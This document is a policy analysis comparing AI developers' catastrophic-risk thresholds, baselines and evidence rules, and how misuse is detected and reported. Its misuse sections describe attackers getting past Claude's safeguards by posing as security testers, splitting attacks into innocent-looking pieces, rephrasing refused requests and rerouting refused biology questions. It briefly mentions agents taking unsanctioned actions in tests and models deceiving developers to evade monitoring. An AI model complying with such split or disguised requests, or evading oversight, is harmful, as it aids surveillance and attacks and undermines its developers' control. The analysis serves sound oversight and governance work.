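Two recent surveys compare how developers fill in these parts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of threat actors in twelve developers' policies as of April 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, compares cyber thresholds. Jackson and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's cyber threshold from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), and Zhang quotes part of Meta's from version 2.0 (April 2026). The Anthropic entries below come from its July 2026 policy.

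| Threshold | Task | Threat actor | Resources | Baseline | Size of uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could be catastrophic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | None given | None given | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Develop and deploy a novel weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | A well-resourced team, for example with recent PhDs | Millions of dollars | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists |
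| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Create a known threat | A novice | None given | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | None given | None given | "Existing bottlenecks" | Removes them |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Develop working exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a goal | None given | None given | None needed | None needed |
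| Google DeepMind, cyber | High-impact cyberattacks | None given | None given | None given | Enough for extra expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, cyber | Find vulnerabilities that would take expert teams a month or more | None given | None given | Human expert teams | "Significantly less cost and/or time" |

For biological and chemical weapons, Google DeepMind and Meta do describe the actors. According to Zhang, Google DeepMind is concerned with "low to medium resourced actors", while Meta distinguishes small cells with low or moderate skills from well-resourced groups of highly skilled people.

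OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes what a model can do in absolute terms, so nobody has to choose a baseline or estimate uplift. It applies even if every competitor's model can do the same. The High threshold is harder to apply because "bottlenecks" differ between attackers. For example, a lone criminal may lack skill, while an intelligence service may lack only staff. In its governance framework, OpenAI specifies who receives the uplift, describing the equivalent tier as substantial uplift to "small organizations".

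Anthropic has no cyber entry in the table because its policy has no cyber threshold. In March 2025 it listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and planned to decide on a threshold in a later version, but the July 2026 policy still doesn't have one. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic describes tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance document.

Most companies describe the size of uplift with adjectives such as "meaningful", "material" or "significant". Jackson and colleagues criticise these words because developers can reinterpret them as models improve. Some companies have used numbers instead. Magic, a small AI developer, set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's first draft framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks.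 OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

Google DeepMind's wording has no number either, but it suggests how to calculate one. The extra expected harm is the number of attackers times the rise in each attacker's chance of success times the damage per successful attack. Suppose 200 criminal groups each have a 1 percent chance per year of a successful attack that causes $500 million of damage, and a new model raises that chance to 3 percent. The extra expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $2 billion a year. If only five groups existed, the same model would add $50 million a year. A developer therefore can't judge whether uplift is "sufficient" without deciding which attackers to count and estimating how many there are.

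### Describing the threat actor

Zhang found that developers describe attackers in very different levels of detail. One of Magic's thresholds concerns a malicious person with three months, $1 million of computing power and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Microsoft defines a biological expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field. Others use only labels, such as OpenAI's "terrorists" and "professional hackers" or Meta's "high-skilled actors". Four of the twelve developers (Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) describe no actor for either weapons or cyberattacks.

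Several companies that describe attackers with vague labels also promise realistic tests. Zhang points out that a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker. Testers often let a model try a task several times and count it as a success if any attempt works. Whether they should allow five attempts or 100 depends on how much time and money the attacker has, which a label such as "well-resourced" doesn't specify.

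The survey covers only published wording, so a company that publishes just a label for an attacker may have a detailed profile in its internal test plans. But outsiders can't check a test against a profile they haven't seen. Zhang also notes that major developers of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published descriptions of attackers. These developers have the most reason to write such descriptions, because they can't withdraw a model after release.

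He proposes that every developer describe an attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table applies his tiers to two invented actors. One is a group of six recent science graduates. The other is the weapons programme of a moderately wealthy state, which has trained staff but none of the world's leading specialists.

| Attribute | What it measures | Novice group | State programme |
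| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication | Ability to run, extend or modify AI models | Basic: types prompts into existing products | Expert: changes a model's weights |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise the actor has without AI | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Skilled: works and solves problems independently |
| Organisational capacity | Size and structure of the group | Group: about 4 to 12 people with an informal leader | Institutional: at least 100 people, with formal records of what they learn |
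| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities it already has | General: whatever the public can get | Dedicated: its own purpose-built laboratories |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Substantial: more than $10 million |
| Time horizon | How long it will keep trying | Sustained: one to six months | Enduring: more than six months |

The profiles lead to different tests. For the novice group, testers would recruit graduates with no relevant laboratory experience and give them an ordinary chat product, a small budget and several months. For the state programme, they would retrain the model, pair it with experienced scientists and spend far more on computing. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they had larger computing budgets, so a test with a small computing budget can badly underestimate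 what a well-funded attacker could do. He also suggests giving the model hints about steps the attacker could already manage, because otherwise it might fail at a step where a real expert wouldn't need its help.

Changing one attribute of the group can change the conclusion. If one of the six graduates can retrain an open-weight model, the group can remove the model's refusals, and a test of the ordinary chat product is then a poor measure of the danger.

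The tiers still leave room for argument, even in Zhang's own examples. He assigns a lone researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products to the second technical tier, which is for people who run their own models. He also puts a criminal gang that rents its infrastructure in the tier for actors that control their own. Zhang acknowledges that the evidence for the highest financial tier is thin. Nearly all of the 40 European terrorist plots he used cost less than $50,000, and his main example above $10 million is Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent programme, at about $69 million in 2026 prices. Still, a written profile lets readers find such mistakes, which the label "moderately capable" would not.

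### Three wordings of one weapons threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its upper weapons threshold twice since March 2025. That month, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) introduced a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the CBRN programmes of moderately resourced states with expert teams. Examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes and dramatically reducing technical barriers.

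Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this wording in February. The new threshold covered significant help to "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)", so the actor no longer had to be a state. It no longer included nuclear and radiological weapons, and it required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the new wording in April.

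The second change came on 26 May and appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). To meet the threshold, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team could then complete the whole process, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes give most of the missing details: how rich the team is, how many specialists there are and which AI models count as the baseline. They also lower the minimum severity to consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19.

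Four invented models would produce different results under the three wordings:

| What the model does | March 2025 | February to May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatly speeds up a state's nuclear weapons programme | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Halves the time a state needs to produce a known nerve agent | Reached | Not reached; the damage is too small | Not reached; the weapon isn't novel |
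| Helps a private team that already has a leading specialist to finish a weapon far worse than COVID-19 sooner | Unclear; the team isn't a state programme | Reached | Probably not reached; the model replaces nobody |
| Lets a team of recent PhDs do without a leading specialist and develop a novel weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Probably reached; a state's team would gain too | Not reached | Reached |

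The May version therefore covers somewhat smaller disasters, but it no longer clearly covers a model that only makes existing experts faster. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". That is reasonable if the shortage of specialists is what prevents these attacks, because a team without one currently can't succeed at all. The change is less reassuring about a team that has a specialist but is short of time.

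The change also makes the threshold easier to debate productively. Readers can now ask whether a team with the model performs as well as a team with the specialist, whereas "substantially uplift" gave them no way to tell whether a tester was wrong. That comparison would be hard to run, because nobody can ethically ask people to build the weapon and there are only a few hundred specialists to recruit from.

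Anthropic replaced the threshold in February 2026. According to Zhang, it acknowledged in the same month that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes. The words he quotes from Anthropic are a little weaker: ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". The old wording was hard to test, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold, though it could make a critic suspicious.

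Anthropic also changed how it would respond if a model reached the threshold. In 2025 it expected to need ASL-4 protections, which are stricter than the ASL-3 protections it used for the lower weapons threshold. It now plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats. It still recommends that the industry as a whole do more, including adopting safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

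### A threshold with an ambiguous comparison

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research included a number from the start of version 3.0, but its meaning was ambiguous. A model would reach the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic conceded in April that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. It had meant the first. The difference matters because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

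The April text in Anthropic's version 3.1 compared the rate of progress with the rate the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". AI also had to be a plausible cause of much of the difference. The comparison created another ambiguity. Suppose AI capabilities have been improving by 10 points a year on some index. Researchers then run out of easy ideas, and progress would fall to 5 points a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10. The rate is twice what it would have been without AI, so the April threshold is met, although progress is no faster than before.

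In July, Anthropic decided that this case should not count. Progress must now be twice the rate expected without AI and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, measured over at least three model generations. In the example, the index would have to rise by 20 points a year. Anthropic made the change because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI only compensates for a slowdown, progress may continue at the same pace.

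The historical comparison is more practical because people can look up how fast models improved in the past, but can only estimate how fast they would have improved without AI. But the revision makes the threshold harder to reach. In the example, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, and the company's staff might already depend on systems they can't fully check. The threshold's other trigger, the ability to replace all the research staff, may cover some of these cases. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

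### Choosing the baseline

OpenAI and Anthropic set some baselines at a past year. OpenAI uses 2021 for biology and chemistry, and Anthropic uses 2023 for novel weapons. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, uses its own researchers' 2024 baseline. Some developers use a baseline that moves. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so each new public tool becomes part of the baseline for the next model.

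This can change the answer. Suppose novices using 2021 tools complete a dangerous task 5 percent of the time, each new model raises their success rate by a fifth, and the threshold is an increase of half.

| Model | Success rate | Rise over 2021 tools | Rise over the previous model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.0% | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 7.2% | 44% | 20% |
| Third | 8.6% | 73% | 20% |
| Fourth | 10.4% | 107% | 20% |

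The third model reaches the threshold with the fixed baseline, but no model reaches it with the moving one, even though novices using the fourth model succeed twice as often as novices did in 2021. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise risks that people would have refused to accept all at once. They criticise most frontier safety frameworks for this. That seems too broad, given OpenAI's 2021 baseline, but the criticism fits a threshold like Amazon's.

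In biology tests from August 2025, OpenAI measured the practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting ability of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A developer would have found that gpt-oss-120b added little help compared with the other open models, but a great deal compared with 2021, when no such models existed.

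The argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model can prevent only the harm it would add to what existing tools already make possible. If a terrorist can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives ordinary researchers of its benefits. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time, because every ordinary model will eventually far exceed the tools of 2021 and the threshold will no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a mediocre one.

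But the argument is weaker when every developer makes it. Five companies could each point to the other four, and the total risk would keep rising even though each had added only a little. A moving baseline also assumes that existing models will remain available in their current form. That is true of downloaded weights, but a competitor could still add safeguards to its online service.

Prices can also change. The 2025 version of Meta's framework, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, used an unusually concrete baseline, comparing the cost of an AI-run attack with the cost of hiring criminals on the black market. But if AI makes hacking cheaper, black-market prices may fall, and an attack run by the next model would then have to cost even less to reach the same threshold.

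Anthropic sets conditions on its own use of the marginal risk argument. They apply if it concludes that AI systems like its own impose high risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how that affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk assessment. These conditions make the argument visible, but Anthropic decides whether the overall risk is high enough for them to apply.

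A drafter could use both baselines for different decisions. A fixed year is better for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because the comparison includes the total change even when progress is gradual, while current tools are better for estimating how much one release would add.

### Two studies of novices

Two studies of people using 2025 AI models seem to reach opposite conclusions about biological uplift. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2 percent of those with AI models completed the core task, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. C. B. C. Zhang and colleagues (2026), who are not connected with the threat-actor survey, tested novices on biosecurity knowledge tasks. According to Zhang's threat-actor survey, novices with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate as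 those with ordinary internet search.

Both results can be right, because laboratory work requires manual skills that the written tasks didn't. A novice may get a correct protocol from a model and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that a step has gone wrong.

The laboratory result is also imprecise. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 in the AI group and five out of 76 in the internet group. A rough 95 percent interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The data are therefore compatible with AI making novices much worse at the task or nearly tripling their chances of success. A trial would need roughly 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

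Whether the models of 2025 reached OpenAI's High threshold for biology thus depends on how a tester reads the threshold. A tester who emphasises "meaningful counterfactual assistance" could cite the fourfold gain in accuracy and conclude that they did. One who emphasises that the help must enable novices to create a threat could cite the laboratory trial and conclude that nobody has shown that they did. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, but the comparison groups in both studies had the internet as it was when the trials took place. The answer also depends on the choice of actor, because a group that keeps trying for six months gets many chances to correct its mistakes and may include someone with laboratory skills.

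Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models yet. The trial by Hong and colleagues is still the best direct evidence about practical work, but it can't show what newer models would add. The written study also used 2025 models, so the difference between the two results comes more from what the studies measured, and how precisely, than from the age of the models.

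### "Shown to be reached" and "cannot be ruled out"

When results are this uncertain, the rule of evidence determines whether safeguards start. The laboratory trial wouldn't trigger them if someone must first show that the model reached the threshold. It would if safeguards start whenever the developer can't rule that out, because an interval that extends to 2.8 doesn't exclude a large increase.

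Anthropic's 2025 policy had a clear, cautious rule that the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The July 2026 policy has no equivalent rule for its thresholds. Instead, Anthropic discusses in its risk reports "whether we believe we've crossed" them. It doesn't specify the tests in advance, because it thinks it can't yet say in detail which ones will be decisive. Developers would still carry some of the burden of proof under Anthropic's recommendations, which ask them for a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more dangerous.

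OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It presents this as an example of its caution but doesn't promise to do so every time. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

OpenAI and David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, appear to disagree about what tests can prove. OpenAI writes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has it. Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons, in a statement that Zhang quotes, that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. They are describing different errors. A model that fails an easy test of a skill every attacker would need probably can't do the harder task. But it may also have failed because the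 testers used poor prompts or gave it no tools. OpenAI accepts this too, and treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The choice of rule affected when OpenAI made decisions about its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it OpenAI's first model at that level. Waiting for a firm finding would have delayed the response by 25 days. A delay at the Critical level matters even before release, because OpenAI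 requires safeguards during development.

The cautious rule also has a weakness. Nobody can rule out anything completely, so unless the rule states a level of confidence, a strict reader could apply it to almost any capable model. A drafter can choose the level by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $50 million in lost business and extra work, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $5 billion of expected harm. The safeguards are worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1 percent. Someone who insisted on 90 percent certainty would be weighing the two mistakes very differently. These figures are invented, and real estimates of the harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

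Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to use probabilities explicitly. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each new test result or real attack updates the estimated chance of harm. A developer could then see that it is getting closer to a threshold, which a yes-or-no rule does not show. They illustrate this with phishing, where there are many cases to learn from. For biological weapons, most of the probabilities would have to come from experts' guesses.

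A threshold with all six parts might read as follows:

> A model reaches this threshold unless the developer can show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model would not double the share of novice groups that complete [a safe laboratory task of similar difficulty], compared with groups that have only the tools of 2021. Each group has $50,000, six months and up to six people with undergraduate science degrees.

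Two testers would be much less likely to disagree about this wording than about "meaningful" help, although they could still argue over whether the safe task is as difficult as the dangerous one. Such a trial would be expensive because it would need hundreds of groups rather than hundreds of people, and the developer would probably have trained a newer model before the trial ended. Most developers would have to rely on cheaper tests and use the safeguards in the meantime.

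## Matching the definition to what can be observed

Tests can show whether a model has reached a capability threshold but not who will misuse it, so someone has to notice misuse when it happens. OpenAI says it might learn of a safety incident through automated monitoring, employee warnings, user feedback, reports from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on or off its platform.

Tests before release, mandatory incident reports and outside audits add to that list, but none of these channels covers everyone. The table shows how six of them apply to four kinds of use. In a separate government deployment, the model runs on systems that the agency or its contractor controls. People who download an open-weight model can run it wherever they choose.

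| Channel | Ordinary customers | Separate government deployment | Developer's internal use | Downloaded open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | Dangerous abilities only | Dangerous abilities only | Dangerous abilities, unless staff use the model before the tests | Dangerous abilities, if testers also retrain the model |
| Live classifiers | Yes | Only if the agency runs them and shares the results | Only if the developer applies them to staff | No |
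| Account investigations | Yes, if the developer keeps records | Usually not | Yes for junior staff, doubtful for executives | Only if the user also has a hosted account |
| Incident reports | Harms the developer learns about | Rarely | Yes, but the developer reports on itself | Rarely |
| Whistleblowers | Rarely | Yes, from officials and contractors | Yes | Only from inside the group using it |
| Outside audits | Yes, if the terms allow it | Only with the government's consent | Yes, if the terms allow it | No |

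### Tests and audits

Pre-release tests have the widest coverage, because a dangerous capability is present no matter who later uses the model. But these tests don't detect misuse that requires only ordinary capabilities, such as an agency using a model to track its critics.

Evaluations also depend heavily on who runs them. Across twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety of these allow or call for self-assessment, while only 30 allow an independent third party, and some offer both. Just six are in binding law. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but companies choose which models to submit, and the institute can't require changes. Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research also rely on access that companies grant voluntarily. Evaluators have complained that this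 access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks.

Auditors, unlike testers, could read the logs of staff use and the contracts with government customers. But if their terms of engagement are to check a company against its own safety framework, and that framework covers only weapons and cyberattacks, they could do an honest job without opening any log of what the executives asked the model to do.

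### How Anthropic found GTG-1002

Live classifiers are programs that score requests and answers in real time and block or flag suspicious ones. Investigators can then examine the whole account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of this kind.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

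The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, each of which looked legitimate by itself. A filter that judges one request at a time has little evidence of such an attack. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, the group was making several requests per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and informed the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

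This worked because the attackers were Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic could connect the thousands of small requests they sent through its service. It acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, Anthropic would have had no requests to connect. A ban also could not undo all the damage, because the group had apparently handed other teams its access to some of the hacked networks.

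### States with ordinary accounts

Anthropic has since found many more state-linked users in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and several cases closely resemble the agency that tracks its critics:

- A user whom Anthropic linked to a municipal cyber police unit in China had Claude Code query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. In a related case, Claude helped to name ten private citizens for "control", which included intercepting petitioners and summoning people for coercive interviews.
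- Two linked Iranian units used 16 accounts. One analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.
- One user, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists.
- A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

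OpenAI reported similar users in October 2025. It said it had banned ChatGPT accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities, and that some of the users had asked for help with proposals to monitor social media.

None of the surveillance in this list would clearly count as a catastrophic risk under the three American state laws. Anthropic found it because its usage policy forbids non-consensual surveillance and the profiling of dissidents, so its investigators had a reason to look. This is good evidence that a company can detect political repression if it defines it as misuse.

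The evidence is weaker on how much repression a company detects. Some of these users were careless, and more careful officials may not appear in the report. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their employers to Claude. A user in China disclosed that he was an information security officer for the state.

The safeguards were also uneven. In one Chinese case, Claude refused a request, then complied when the user rephrased it. In another, it complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but it did worse when he split the work into innocent-looking pieces.

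Companies sometimes learn about misuse they might have missed through other channels. Anthropic investigated a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. But a tip only helps when the user has an account with a company that monitors its service.

Users can also leave the monitored service or hide from it. The Malian platform runs on local models at the customer's site, so banning the consultant ended his engineering help but did not affect the surveillance. In another case, a platform for life scientists reached Claude through a zero-data-retention service, where the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. A classifier may still block a request, but investigators have nothing to read afterwards. The platform's operator regained access within days of the first bans, then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would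 refuse went to more permissive models.

Counts of banned accounts measure only the misuse that a company detects. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators had identified them. Nobody can tell from that number whether Anthropic missed another 100 accounts or another 10,000.

### The developer's own government and its large clients

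None of the state-linked cases above involves the US government, or a large company using Claude under a negotiated contract. Anthropic's report does include private firms, such as an Istanbul company that sold an election-manipulation platform and an apparent Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. Larger firms appear in cases where Anthropic is the victim. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Moonshot and DeepSeek are among the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of copying its models.

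There are several possible reasons why the US government is missing from these cases. It may not have abused Claude. It may have used Claude in ways that its contract allowed but that Anthropic would ban other customers for. It may have broken its contract on systems that Anthropic can't inspect; a federal judge found that the company does not see the Department of War's prompts. Or Anthropic may know of a breach and prefer not to publish it. The public reports don't show which explanation is right, so the government's absence is not evidence of either good conduct or abuse.

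Anthropic seems to name America's partners as well as its adversaries, since the Emirates are a close American partner. Access is a simpler explanation for most of the pattern. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Iran, so an official there who uses it has already broken the rules, and is using the consumer accounts that Anthropic monitors best. A government with a contract has its own deployment and its own terms. The team that writes the threat reports could easily make this clear by listing the deployments it can inspect.

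Companies do publish some internal incidents. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK institute each described AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. But these were failures to control a model, which engineers have every reason to investigate, while an executive who uses the model against a competitor has a strong motive to prevent an investigation.

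### What developers must report

Mandatory reports could reveal cases that a company would rather keep quiet, but only if the law's definition of an incident includes them. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
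- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including theft of its weights.

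The two definitions give different answers for these invented events:

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, for companies that signed the Code |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Yes, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Not necessarily |
| A criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's network, and one patient dies | No | Yes, if the model contributed to the death |
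| An agency uses a model to select critics for detention | No | Possibly, unless the national security exemption applies |

The EU's definition is much more likely than California's to include misuse by customers. According to a 2026 study by Gomez and colleagues, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, neither system requires developers to report near misses or lets anyone escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. California comes close to a near-miss rule for one kind of event (second row of the table). The Code also mentions near misses, but developers first decide whether the event seriously undermines their own case that the model's risk is acceptable.

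Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry" because developers can see the safety problems and choose which ones to escalate. OpenAI, for example, first decides whether an event counts as an incident under its own response plan, which covers more than the law does, and then decides whether the law requires a report. This order is sensible, but nobody outside the company sees the events it excludes at either step.

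Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines run from two to 15 days. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that occasional checks leave regulators poorly equipped to oversee AI agents, which act with little supervision, or to intervene in what they do. GTG-1002 supports this argument, because Claude could find and exploit a weakness within hours. A regulator who read about it two weeks later could learn from the case but not stop it. The paper also notes that the EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's separate reporting rule for those systems may have little to apply to until then.

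Reporting duties are weaker elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues say a working duty has four elements: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a penalty. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, 19 state no penalty, and only three state both a deadline and a penalty. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. None of those outside the EU legally requires companies that build general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

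Some governments instead extend their existing reporting rules for banks, data breaches or cyber incidents. This is quick because the regulator already knows the firms. But an AI incident that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not trigger those rules. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority dealt with this by telling firms to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion.

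Brazil's courts already have to report AI incidents to a judicial body, and Japanese ministries have to report them within the government under its purchasing rules. This creates a record, but nobody outside the state has to be told about the incidents.

### Employees who speak up

Insiders can reveal uses that no classifier covers and no company would disclose voluntarily. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An appeals court later held that the statute the government relied on did not authorise the collection. Monitoring by a technology vendor would probably not have detected the programme, because the agency held the records on its own systems.

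SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A report that accuses an officer or director does not have to go to that person, which makes this one of the few rules that directly address a chief executive investigating himself.

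But the protection is limited by the law's narrow definition. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out the engineer who installs a model for an intelligence agency. It would do little even for a safety researcher who discovered that the agency was profiling critics, because that isn't a catastrophic risk under the statute. An older California law protects any employee who reports conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal, but it doesn't help much when the conduct is harmful but lawful. The EU's whistleblower rules have a similar problem, because they protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, and an exempt use can't breach the Act.

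A leak also becomes much less likely if the agency that tracks its critics needs only five analysts instead of 300. Suppose each analyst has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the programme. The chance that at least one reports it is then about 95 percent with 300 analysts and about 5 percent with five. The 1 percent figure is invented, and real analysts influence each other.

### Bans without a monitor

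A legislature that bans a use could also say who must look for it. In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues checked whether 127 prohibitions in their twenty jurisdictions did so. Some of the prohibitions were binding and others were in guidance or unpassed bills, and the study excluded defence and national security. Fifty-six percent do not mention who would notice a breach. Of the rest, more than half leave the regulated party to monitor itself, 30 percent don't explicitly name a monitor, and 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, name somebody else. These outside monitors include the police in Taiwan, a Japanese ministry that buys AI, and the official who runs elections in Singapore.

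Absolute bans, the strictest rules, are the least likely to specify a way of detecting a breach, and 27 of the 39 specify none. Conditional bans do so more often because they usually belong to an existing system of supervision, such as product safety law. Absolute bans appear more often in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a reputation.

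Schwab and colleagues note that these figures describe only what the texts specify, not what anyone does in practice. A murder statute doesn't name a monitor either, and the police still investigate murders because somebody finds a body or reports a missing person. Fraud victims also complain once they notice that their money has gone. But someone whom an agency has secretly profiled doesn't know there is anything to complain about until the police arrive, and may never learn that a model selected them. A ban that names no monitor is therefore tolerable when victims can recognise the harm, but close to useless when the harm is covert.

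### What a detection rate leaves out

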